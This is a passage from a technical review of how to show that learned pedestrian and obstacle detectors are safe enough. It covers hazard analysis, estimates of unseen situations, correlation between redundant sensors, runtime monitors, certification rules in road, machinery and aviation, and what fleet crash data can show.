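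### Deliberate deception

A miss rate measured in ordinary traffic applies only when difficult situations occur by chance. Someone who wants to cause a crash can look for a situation where the detector fails and create it on purpose. A weakness that affects one in a million ordinary encounters could then affect every encounter that person arranges.

Feldman and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit the effect of flashing lights, which they found in ordinary equipment. They reported it to Tesla, which replied that its programme for reporting security flaws did not cover deliberate changes to a car's surroundings.

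More ordinary driving doesn't solve this problem, because an attacker isn't bound by the operational profile. The assurance case needs a separate argument about who might attack the system, what they could do, and how the vehicle limits the harm. Testers can support that argument by searching for inputs that make the detector fail, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

### Hazard analysis for perception

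Before any testing, engineers can look for possible failures with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. In a chemical plant, they apply guidewords such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each flow to prompt ideas about what could go wrong. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) adapts the guidewords to the information that a perception system passes to the software that makes driving decisions. That software usually has no other source to check this information against.

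The table gives seven of their ten guidewords, with examples that they use or that fit their definitions:

| Guideword | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | A relevant object is missing | A pedestrian partly hidden by a tree |
| More | Several irrelevant objects appear | Joins in concrete reported as taxiway lines |
| As well as | An object appears that isn't there | A cloud reported as a crossing truck |
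| Other than | The label is wrong | The moon reported as an amber traffic light |
| Reverse | A value has the wrong sign | A pedestrian walking away reported as approaching |
| Late | The report comes too late to act safely | A person first reported after the last safe braking point |
| Intermittent | An object or its label comes and goes | Herzberg's changing labels in Tempe |

"Less" and "part of" cover further kinds of missing objects, and "early" covers reports that could trigger an unnecessary response.

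Engineers start from a scenario, such as keeping in lane on a motorway, and choose a piece of information, such as the distance to the car in front. For each guideword, they write down how the information could be wrong, what could have caused the error, and what hazard it could create. They then add a safety requirement where they need one. For example, applying "reverse" to the distance to the car in front gives a negative distance. This is physically impossible, so a simple requirement is for the software to reject it.

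For the example camera, the guideword "no" leads directly to the entry "fails to report a person in the vehicle's path". The engineers then have to think of causes. They would probably list darkness, dirt and people behind parked cars, but might well leave out reflective strips, which people wear to be more visible. The guidewords are much better at covering the ways an output can be wrong than the situations that could cause the error.

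Molloy and McDermid acknowledge that the number of combinations can become unmanageable, and suggest skipping guidewords that only repeat earlier findings. They leave common-cause failures, where one condition makes several channels fail together, to later work. They illustrate the method on parts of a driver-assistance system and had begun trying it on a small delivery robot, so no one has yet measured what share of real failures it would find.

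Engineers can also put a hazard on the list and then give it too little attention. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for malfunctions, rates each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver can control it. Low-risk combinations are rated "quality management" (QM), which is outside the standard's safety classes. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers wrongly treat QM-rated parts as free of hazards.

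Their hypothetical example is a hands-off driving feature that switches on where it shouldn't because a learned model has misjudged the road. They rate the possible injuries as severe and the driver's control as normal, yet the feature gets a QM rating, which the standard's table allows for that combination only if the situation is rare. ISO 21448 still requires engineers to assess the remaining risk, even if no part has broken.

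### Estimating what nobody has seen

Driving reveals rare blind spots slowly. Suppose the example camera has ten blind spots, each causing a miss in one of every 50,000 encounters, with no overlap between them. Together they cause one miss in 5,000 encounters, which is twice the limit. A test of 29,956 encounters would reveal four or five of them on average. If developers fixed those, the rest would still cause about one miss in 9,000 encounters.

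Testers can estimate how much they have yet to see with the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. They sort their recorded encounters into types, such as "adult with a pushchair, dusk, wet road", and count the types that occur exactly once. If there are N₁ of these in n encounters, then

share of future encounters of unseen types ≈ N₁ ÷ n

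We can see why by removing one encounter at random from the log and treating it as the next to arrive. Its type is new only if no other encounter in the log has the same type. This is true of exactly N₁ of the n encounters, so the probability that the removed encounter's type is new is N₁/n.

If 12 types occur exactly once in 10,000 encounters, about 0.12% of future encounters will be of types that nobody has recorded. If the camera missed one in 12 of those, they would add 0.0012 ÷ 12, or one in 10,000, to its miss rate. The camera would then reach its limit even if it never missed anyone of a familiar type.

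A good detector may well detect most people of unseen types. The best available evidence is how it performs on the 12 types that occurred once, provided developers kept those encounters out of training. But even if it detected all 12 people, testers could be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 22% of people of unseen types. At that rate, unseen types alone would cause one miss in about 3,800 encounters.

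More driving reduces the unseen share, but perhaps slowly. If 100,000 encounters contained 60 types that occurred once, the estimate would be 0.06%, so ten times as much driving would only have halved the earlier figure of 0.12%. That earlier figure is also uncertain because it is based on only 12 types that occurred once, and another 10,000 encounters could easily have given 7 or 18.

The estimate assumes that the encounters are independent and that future ones follow the same operational profile. Eight encounters in the same fog could make a rare type look common. A new electric scooter design, a move to another country or a deliberate attack could introduce types that the estimate doesn't allow for.

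The result also depends on how testers define a type. If they record every detail, each encounter is unique and the estimate is 100%. If they use only "pedestrian" and "cyclist", the estimate soon falls to zero, even if the camera has never encountered anyone in reflective strips. Testers should fix the definitions before looking at the data, using details that could plausibly affect detection, though they may not know which details those are. The count also omits anyone whom both the camera and the annotators miss.

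## Do a second sensor and a runtime monitor reduce what must be shown?

A person the example camera's model has not learned to recognise may still reflect a lidar's laser beam. If the car brakes when either sensor reports someone, a miss is dangerous only when both sensors miss the same person. Two sensors that each miss one person in 100 might then replace a camera that misses one in 10,000, and would be much easier to build and test.

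### Joint misses

Suppose each sensor has a miss rate of p. If their misses are independent, both miss a person with probability p², and 0.01² is one in 10,000. If they tend to miss the same people, the joint rate is higher by an amount called the covariance:

covariance = P(both miss) − p²

For two sensors that always miss the same people, the covariance is p(1 − p). Dividing by this value gives the correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent misses and 1 for identical ones. Rearranging,

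P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at 0.01 and ρ at 0.1, the probability that both sensors miss someone is 0.0001 + 0.00099, or about 11 in 10,000. When the camera misses someone, the lidar has an 11% chance of missing them too, compared with 1% if the misses were independent.

Correlation matters even more when misses are rarer. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues for separate sensing channels and uses a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵, roughly the rate at which human drivers crash. Two independent channels with that failure probability would fail together with a probability of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. A correlation of 0.01 between their failures would make that 500 times higher.

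### How much data independence takes

About 370 encounters without a miss by either sensor are enough to show, with 95% confidence overall, that each sensor misses at most one person in 100. That is far fewer than the 29,956 encounters needed to show that the camera alone misses at most one in 10,000. However, the smaller test supports a joint miss rate of one in 10,000 only if the two sensors' misses are independent.

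Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculated how much data it would take to show that. Even if the true correlation is zero, showing that it is below ρ₀ takes about

N ≈ z² ÷ ρ₀²

encounters, where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. For a correlation below 0.01, that comes to about 27,000, and a correlation of 0.01 would still double the joint miss rate.

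The saving disappears because testers have to study the same rare event either way. Suppose they test the lidar only on people the camera has missed. To show that the lidar misses at most one in 100 of them, they need to test it on 299 such people without a miss. If the camera misses one person in 100, finding those 299 people takes 29,900 encounters on average.

Engineers who want this reduction therefore have to justify independence by argument. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW did this for its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. The camera, lidar and radar each check whether the car is keeping a safe distance, and the car switches to a fallback if at least two of them detect that it isn't.

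A vote of two out of three limits both kinds of error. The table assumes that each sensor misses 1% of people, raises a false alarm on 1% of occasions when nobody is there, and errs independently of the others:

| The car brakes when | People missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors reports someone | 1 in 10,000 | 199 in 10,000 |
| Both of two sensors report someone | 199 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
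| At least two of three sensors report someone | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |

Werling and colleagues suppose, as an example, that the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. To allow for luck, they add one to each count of misses and two to the number of encounters. If the sensors miss pedestrians independently, the vote fails in about 1.1 encounters in 100,000. Testing the whole system directly would take about 100,000 encounters to reach the same estimate, so independence reduces the testing needed by a factor of 100. But if the misses of each pair of sensors had a correlation of 0.1, the vote would fail at least 25 times as often.

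Berk and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a synthetic case study of majority voting, where they found that testing is feasible if errors are only weakly dependent. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that statistical models of dependent failures exist, but say the dependence is hard to estimate from rare failures.

### Common-cause failures

Sensors can miss the same people without affecting each other. Suppose heavy rain makes up 1% of encounters, and each sensor misses 32% of people in heavy rain and 0.69% in other conditions. Each sensor misses one person in 100 overall. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both sensors miss about 11 people in 10,000, the same as if their misses had an overall correlation of 0.1.

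Engineers try to avoid such common-cause failures by choosing sensors that work in different ways. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that camera and lidar errors stay approximately independent even in bad weather, because the camera tends to miss objects while the lidar tends to report objects that aren't there. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024), which compared three camera detectors with three lidar detectors, provides some support for this. Whether the camera detectors found a pedestrian depended more on distance and apparent size, while the lidar detectors were more sensitive to the pedestrian's speed and other attributes.

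Joint misses are a more direct test. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same nuScenes recordings and checked which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The last two columns of the table follow from their counts:

| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Correlation |
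|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% | 0.31 |
| Within 10 metres | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10 to 30 metres | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| Beyond 50 metres | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |

Distance is one of the common causes, because both detectors perform worse on distant objects. This partly explains why the correlation is higher for all objects than for those within 30 metres.

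The miss rates are high because misses are counted per image, distant and largely hidden objects are included, and a badly placed box counts as a miss. The correlation could differ for sensors that miss far fewer people. But even at a correlation of 0.16, the lowest in the table, two sensors that each miss one person in 100 would both miss about 17 people in 10,000.

Cao and colleagues leave radar to later work. Radar may not detect what other sensors miss. Werling and colleagues report that both radar and lidar software can struggle to tell a stationary object from the background, so they estimate each sensor's performance separately for each kind of scenario, such as a stopped car partly blocking the lane. They also recommend training the channels on separate data.

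Separate training data helps, but perhaps not much. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters. When both networks learned from the same images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71. Using separate images reduced the correlation to about 0.58, while changing the networks' design or starting values made almost no difference. Each network trained on separate images misread about 10% of letters. At that correlation, both networks would misread the same letter about 6.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% if their errors were independent.

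Training networks to have uncorrelated errors was possible, but each network then performed worse. Showing the networks different views of a three-dimensional digit reduced the correlation more effectively, though still not enough to give the full saving in test data. These are toy problems with a single kind of input, so they are weak evidence about cameras and lidars, but they show that separate development doesn't guarantee independence.

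Equipment faults can also affect several sensors together. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a calibration fault, which shifts the measured positions of objects while each sensor still appears to work normally. Combining the sensors' data doesn't correct the shift unless something monitors the calibration.

A car with several sensors may not have several channels, because many systems feed camera and lidar data into one learned model, which can come to depend on one of the two sensors. When *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) removed all the lidar points from the input of such models, they detected nothing, even with intact camera images. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers rather than by the number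 of sensors.

### Six channels for a freight train

The 2023 risk assessment by Gleirscher and colleagues shows how much independence can strengthen an argument. They consider a driverless freight train that travels at up to 120 km/h and uses only cameras to detect obstacles on the track. The train may miss an obstacle at most once in 10 million hours, the highest failure rate SIL 3 allows. They judge this strict enough because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train.

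A single neural network would fail far more often than the limit allows. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude from published results that neither neural nor conventional image processing currently misses less than 2% of obstacles. They assume that the train meets an obstacle, or has degraded camera images, twice a day. At a 2% miss rate, one channel would therefore fail about 1.7 × 10⁻³ times an hour, nearly 17,000 times the limit.

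The proposed solution starts with a module that has two channels, each with its own camera, processor board and power supply. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle if either channel detects one, and uses the shorter distance if their distances differ. It also reports a fault if the channels' outputs differ for long.

Three such modules then work together, each with different software and training. If they don't all agree, the train brakes immediately. With a miss rate of 4% for every channel, the calculation goes as follows:

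| Design | Chance of missing an obstacle | Dangerous misses per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module of two channels | 0.04² = 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three modules | 0.0016³ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

(Gleirscher and colleagues give 6 × 10⁻⁵ for one module, but their own inputs lead to the figure in the table.)

The final rate is almost 300 times better than the limit, but it is valid only if the six miss rates can be multiplied. If one obstacle in 830,000 were invisible to all six channels, perhaps a dark object in a dark cutting, those misses alone would reach the limit.

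Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test for independence between a module's two channels. For each test image, software identifies the pixels essential to each channel's result. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two sets of pixels are related by comparing how often combinations occur with how often they would occur by chance. If the sets are related, the developers retrain the network or change its design.

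This test doesn't show that the channels fail independently, as the calculation requires. Two channels could rely on different pixels and still both miss an obstacle in deep shadow. Two good channels should often rely on the same pixels, because those pixels show the obstacle, and they would then fail the test. Finding no relation in a limited set of images also doesn't show that the correlation is close to zero. The calculation treats the three modules as independent because their training and software differ.

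The paper treats weather separately, as a common cause that the system can detect. Dense fog produces a series of identical images without shapes, and a sandstorm produces something like white noise. According to the paper, at least one channel should detect either condition and stop the train. That seems reasonable for dense fog, but less so for light mist that hides only small or distant obstacles.

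One proposed method for finding a channel's blind spots is to sort obstacle images into classes, each made up of images the channel treats alike, and draw images at random until every class has appeared. The next step is to calculate how many draws would probably have revealed one more class if the channel had overlooked it. For a class that makes up one image in 10,000, that takes about 30,000 draws at 95% confidence, as many as the ordinary zero-miss test. The method can reveal only obstacles that are in the image collection.

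### Three kinds of runtime monitor

A runtime monitor is another kind of second channel. It has to detect that the camera may have missed a person, but it doesn't have to find the person. The safety template by Bloomfield and colleagues surrounds a learned component with an environmental guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also recommends monitoring several things at once, including the sensor data, the surrounding conditions and the model's outputs.

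**Monitors of the environment** check whether the vehicle is still in its operating domain. A rain sensor, for example, might slow the car in a downpour. These monitors are fairly easy to understand and test, but they can fail too, as Tesla's visibility check did in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed.

**Monitors of the model's internal state** look for unusual activity inside the network. Developers record the values of its units on training images and calculate each unit's mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. In the simplest version, the monitor then scores a new image by how far its values aᵢ are from those means:

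score = Σ ((aᵢ − μᵢ) ÷ σᵢ)²

A runtime monitor can compute a score from a detector's internal values and raise an alarm if the score is above a threshold. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor for lidar detectors that uses statistics of these values. The paper reviews earlier research which found that the first layers of a lidar detector give more useful warnings than the last, because they keep more spatial detail.

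**Monitors of the output** check whether the detections make sense. For example, SMIRK's hand-written rules reject detections of pedestrians in mid-air. Monitors can also check that a person doesn't vanish from one image to the next.

A confident, stable error can pass all three. Suppose the example camera treats a person behind a low umbrella as part of the background. The rain is light, so the environment monitor raises no alarm. The network represents the scene as an ordinary wet street, so its internal values resemble those for one. The output contains no box in any image, so no box looks implausible or disappears between images. *TRIM* similarly notes that a missed object may leave no candidate detection whose confidence score a monitor could check.

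Some newer monitors, including the one in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026), try to predict misses directly. Another option is to compare the camera with a different sensor, such as a lidar, which could detect a solid object where the camera detects only road. However, *TRIM* notes that manufacturers may not find it worthwhile to add a sensor just for monitoring.

### Detection rates and false stops

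Like a detector, a monitor needs a threshold that balances misses against false alarms. SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images, which could only reject detections, removed 88% of the wrong boxes and 3% of the correct ones.

Suppose instead that a monitor stops the car whenever it flags a possible miss, and that the camera misses one person in 1,000. To cut dangerous misses to one in 10,000, the monitor has to catch 90% of the camera's misses. If it also raises a false alarm in 3% of encounters where the camera does detect the person, it will cause about 33 false stops for every miss it catches. At one encounter an hour, the car will stop falsely about once every 33 hours.

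The monitor also runs when nobody is there. If it raised a false alarm on 3% of all images, a car that takes ten images a second would get over 1,000 false alarms an hour. If every alarm stopped the car, limiting false stops to one in 1,000 hours would allow only one false alarm in 36 million images. Developers can require several alarms in a row before the car stops, but this delays the response and doesn't help with false alarms that persist.

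False stops can cause rear-end collisions, and a stopped train blocks the line behind it. Gleirscher and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for their design, but any one of its six channels can stop the train. If each channel raised one false alarm in 100 hours, and these rarely coincided, the train would stop unnecessarily about every 17 hours. An operator might then loosen the thresholds, and the miss rates in the safety calculation would no longer apply.

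A milder response makes false alarms less disruptive. Werling and colleagues describe a system that reduces speed in heavy rain, asks the driver to take over or brings the car to a safe state, depending on the situation. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h because of a false alarm is mostly a nuisance, and if the alarm is real, the car needs only about half the distance to stop that it would need at 50 km/h.

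Developers also need evidence that the monitor works. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of the camera's misses, they need to test it on 29 misses and have it catch them all. A camera that misses one person in 1,000 produces that many in about 29,000 encounters, so again the monitor hardly reduces the testing needed. Developers could collect misses faster from old recordings or staged encounters, but would then need to show that these resemble the misses in service. The monitor's threshold may also work less well in new conditions, as the lidar rejection threshold did in rain.

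### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor?

Tesla's Full Self-Driving relies on cameras alone, while BMW's system also uses lidar and radar. The two approaches need different evidence to show that they are safe.

The best evidence for adding a lidar is that it finds many objects the camera misses. In Cao and colleagues' data, the lidar detector found 36% of the pedestrians the camera detector missed, and 72% of the missed objects within 10 metres. Combining the sensors in one model also raised mean average precision, from 55.0% for the camera detector and 65.5% for the lidar detector to 72.1% for the best combined model. A lidar should also help in the dark because it provides its own light.

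Supporters of cameras alone can reply that none of this provides a miss rate for the whole car. Extra sensors bring calibration faults and disagreements that software has to resolve, and multiplying the sensors' miss rates depends on a correlation between their misses that nobody has shown. A manufacturer with a large fleet could instead test its camera system directly. A million cars with one encounter each per day would produce 29,956 encounters in about 43 minutes.

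This reply is right about the multiplication, but manufacturers can also test a car with lidar directly, and a large fleet doesn't supply the ground truth. A camera-only car has no record of the people its cameras missed, except those the driver brakes for or the car hits. Even a manufacturer that doesn't fit extra sensors to every car needs some independent record of who was there.

A small test fleet with reference lidars could provide part of that record. But if testers relied only on a lidar detector like the one in Cao and colleagues' study, they would overlook 28% of the camera's misses within 10 metres, because the lidar missed those objects too. They would still need staged encounters or people to check the recordings.

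## What do certifiers accept, and what can evidence from service add?

The standards and laws for learned detectors call for documents, tests and an argument that connects the two. They don't set a maximum miss rate or a number of encounters to test, and mostly leave the numbers to the developer.

### Road vehicles: ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 21448 requires a manufacturer to decide how much risk is acceptable, look for conditions that could trigger hazardous behaviour, and show that the remaining risk, including risk from situations nobody has identified yet, is low enough. It gives little guidance on how to train or test a model. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from December 2024, covers training and testing. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies that specification to a camera that detects stop signs.

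The example starts from a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, which Hawkins does not specify. Engineers derive a requirement for the detector from this number, allowing for braking distance and the number of images per sign. The detector must find a stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. Other requirements limit false detections and cap position error at 1.2 metres. The engineers then replace all three requirements with a single target for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

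The developer has to produce evidence at each stage:

| Stage | Evidence required | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Safety requirements traced to those of the vehicle, and a list of known weaknesses | 95% of frames within 80 metres |
| Data | Requirements for the data, and an analysis of gaps | About 52,000 images, plus synthetic ones because too few showed heavy rain |
| Design | Reasons why the chosen kind of model can meet the requirements | A YOLO detector, adapted from one for an autonomous truck |
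| Verification | Test cases with pass and fail criteria | Images collected by people outside the development team, including obscured signs in fog and low light |

If the detector meets its requirements only in some conditions, the developer must tell the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. In the example, the chosen model kept its precision above 0.90 up to an artificial haze level of 0.5, so those engineers would have to deal with thicker fog another way.

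This is a sensible list of evidence, but it is only weakly linked to how many signs the detector misses. A detector could miss one stop sign in 20 completely, find the others in every frame, and still meet the 95% requirement. The precision target is even less closely related to the number of missed signs. Hawkins says developers must justify that target against the original requirements, but to do so they would need data on whole encounters with signs.

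The data requirements are also hard to meet. The example lists six conditions, such as rain, glare and damage to the sign, which can combine in 1,728 ways. With 43 types of sign, one image of each type in each combination would take 74,304 images, more than the whole data set. Ruling out impossible combinations would reduce that number, but most of the remaining combinations would still have only one or two images.

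ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for testing with equivalence classes and boundary values, which Morikawa and Matsubara had ruled out for learned software. Testers can still use these methods to organise test cases, as long as nobody treats a pass on one case as evidence that the rest of its class would pass.

### Machinery: the EU regulation

The EU's new Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", even if the manufacturer has followed every relevant standard. Many other safety components need no outside assessment if they meet the standards.

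The manufacturer must supply a risk assessment and technical documentation. Where safety depends on sensor data, the documentation describes the system's capabilities and limits and how the manufacturer developed, tested and validated it. The machine must also record data about its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must be able to correct the machine's behaviour at any time. These requirements don't specify a miss rate, so the assessor has to judge whether the test evidence is good enough.

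It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a detector that stops learning before it goes on sale, as the example camera does. A manufacturer could argue that such a model no longer evolves, so the mandatory assessment doesn't apply. But a frozen model is just as hard to test for missed people, so exempting it would make little sense for safety.

### Aviation: rules still in draft

Aviation authorities decide how much evidence software needs based on the worst effect its failure could have. A failure of level A software could be catastrophic, while a failure of level D software has only minor effects.

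Code review can't establish what a neural network will detect, so EASA asks for "learning assurance", which is evidence about how developers collected the data, trained the model and tested it. EASA says its research project on machine-learning approval concentrated on evidence that the data are representative, that the model generalises to new data, and that the model is robust.

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in aviation in November 2025. They cover Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work together with people (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general rules to each area of aviation. Public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September (Ryan, *EASA Prepares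 for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026).

The matching industry standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also late. In August 2025, the two bodies writing it, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), planned to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development that June, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives a target of 31 December 2026. Developers were therefore still working from drafts at the start of December 2026.

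### The FAA and Daedalean landing project

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) gives an unusually detailed public account of how Daedalean and the FAA took a camera-based landing system through a draft approval process. The project ran from September 2020 to September 2021. It was meant to inform future rules, so it could not end in a certificate.

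The system's camera takes six images a second. One neural network finds the runway and another works out its outline. Ordinary code then calculates the aircraft's position, using the runway's width from a database, and a filter smooths the result. The system is meant to give guidance from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the runway, in daylight, with visibility of more than 4 km.

The process adds steps to normal software development. Developers write requirements for the data, test the trained model on separate data, and test it again on the aircraft's computer, because compressing the model to fit can change its behaviour. Someone independent then confirms that none of the test data was used in training.

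On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 made two test flights in Florida with two FAA staff on board. The report's summary counts 18 approaches and its appendix lists 20. Some were to runways in the training data and others to new ones. On the first approach, guidance began 1.9 nautical miles out and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track most of the way. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well, but they also report failures:

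- On two approaches to a new runway, several runways were in view and the system failed to lock on to the right one. It recognised that its estimates were unreliable and gave no guidance.
- In sharp turns it lost the runway for a few seconds, because the test computer could run the runway detector only once every 1.4 seconds.
- Between airports it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway.
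- An error in the database's runway width made the estimated distance and height too low.
- In the evening, FAA pilots could see a runway that the system did not detect. The last landing took place in light well below the system's limits.

The aircraft also flew without the check for unfamiliar images, which was unfinished. Even with that check, twenty approaches would be too few to establish much about reliability. If all twenty had been perfect, they would have shown with 95% confidence only that the system fails on fewer than about one approach in seven.

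How much reliability the system needs depends on who is flying. Balduzzi and colleagues rated the effects of its failures for two uses:

| Failure | Advice to a pilot | Fully autonomous landing |
|---|---|---|
| No runway detected | Minor | Minor |
| Wrong guidance without a warning | Major | Catastrophic |
| Loss of the system's self-monitoring | Major | Catastrophic |

A missed runway is only a minor failure because the pilot or another system can land the aircraft some other way. When the example camera fails to report a person, there is no such fallback, because the person doesn't know they need to get out of the way.

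To give a statistical guarantee, Balduzzi and colleagues calculated how far the second network's average error could differ from its measured error. They had no large enough test set, so they assumed for illustration that a million test images would give the same results as their validation images. They also left out one runway with large errors. Collecting the million images would take 46 hours of flying, and 20 people would need about six weeks to label them.

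The calculation treats those images as independent, but in the report's data, errors stayed correlated for about three seconds, or 18 images. A million images would therefore be equivalent to only about 55,000 independent ones, or fewer if errors also persist from one approach to the next at the same runway.

The same problem affects the estimate of how often the system would lose track of a runway. If the detector misses 10% of images independently, and the system loses track after ten misses in a row, the chance of this happening in five minutes is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. But ten images span only 1.7 seconds. If the runway detector's misses persist as long as the second network's errors, the true chance could be far higher. Balduzzi and colleagues say a complete assessment would have to include such correlations.

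They also report gaps in the data. When they divided the possible approach positions into 1,000 boxes, about 300 contained no images. The data included no runways wider than 50 metres, no desert surroundings and too little bad weather.

### Has anyone certified a learned vision sensor?

In aviation, there is no public record of such a certificate. In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager said the agency's framework would allow it to certify a Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). An undated article by Dubois, *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names two likely first uses within 12 months: warning pilots that they may overrun the runway, and then detecting other aircraft. Both uses assist a pilot, who remains in charge.

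The FAA is still working out what it would accept. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA report from June, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify learned systems with confidence. A month later, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, wrote that existing standards may be inadequate. They tried an alternative based on three properties: the requirements must describe what people need, the system must meet them, and anything else the system does must be harmless.

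Paul and colleagues' test case is a hypothetical level A system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line after landing. It has three cameras, each with its own neural network. The images come from a flight simulator, with one aircraft model, one runway and one camera position. The model's squared error was 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the other conditions. The paper shows what a level A safety argument could look like, but its evidence falls far short of what a real aircraft would need.

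Authorities have approved many cars that use cameras with learned detectors, but they approve a function of the car, such as emergency braking, rather than the detector's miss rate. UN Regulation 152, which applies in Europe, requires a car to brake for a pedestrian dummy in set test-track scenarios. A camera that misses one person in 1,000 would almost certainly pass, because the test includes far fewer than 1,000 encounters. BMW's traffic-jam system lets the driver look away from the road, but its safety argument relies on three kinds of sensor and a limited operating domain.

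### What crash rates show

Once cars are on the road, a large fleet soon covers more distance than any test programme. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. The taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. This is strong evidence that the whole system, in the cities where it drives, protects pedestrians better than human drivers do. (Several of the researchers work for Waymo.)

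It is much weaker evidence about any one sensor. Suppose that c is the share of the camera's misses that nothing else corrects. Then

crashes per encounter = miss rate × c

Fleets whose cameras have very different miss rates can have the same crash record. A fleet with one crash in 10 million encounters could have a camera that misses one person in 10,000, if other sensors, the planner or the pedestrian prevent a crash in all but one of every 1,000 misses. It could also have a camera that misses one person in 100, if they prevent a crash in all but one of every 100,000 misses.

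The difference matters when the rest of the car changes. If the manufacturer puts the second camera into a cheaper car without lidar, and only 99% of its misses are now harmless, the car will crash in one of every 10,000 encounters. The manufacturer could not have predicted this from the old crash record.

Studies of automatic emergency braking have a similar limit. In 2022, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found that pedestrian crash rates were 27% lower for cars with pedestrian braking than for cars without it, but she found no sign of a benefit on unlit roads at night. In a 2025 study by PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the American government, pedestrian braking reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 9%.

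These figures don't mean that the cameras missed 73% or 91% of people. Some of the cars that crashed had probably detected the person too late, or braked but not hard enough. And when an attentive driver brakes in time, a miss doesn't appear in the crash data at all. The result for unlit roads still helps developers decide where to look for misses.

For years, the main public statistic on self-driving cars was the number of "disengagements", when a test driver took over or the system handed back control. Waymo reported one for about every 11,000 miles in California in 2018. These counts are now mostly of historical interest. Companies had some freedom to decide which takeovers to report, and a driver who also failed to notice a pedestrian the system had missed would have no reason to take over.

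### CUBICS: counting misses by situation

If a manufacturer has an independent record of who was present, it can measure the camera's own miss rate in "shadow mode", where the detector processes live images but does not control the car. CUBICS, the August 2026 method by Herd and colleagues that showed poor recall in fog, turns such results into estimates for each situation and for the whole operating domain.

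The developer first divides the operating domain into situations, such as "rain, night". For each one, the software counts the detections r and the misses s. It then splits its confidence into three parts that add up to 1:

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

The expected detection rate is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty. That share is normally a half, so an untested situation starts at 50%. In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector found 5 people and missed 17, which gives a belief of 0.21, a disbelief of 0.71, an uncertainty of 0.08 and an expected detection rate of 25%. The data for fog at night contained only one truck, which the detector missed. The method gives an expected rate of 33% instead of zero, with a high uncertainty of 0.67 because there is almost no data.

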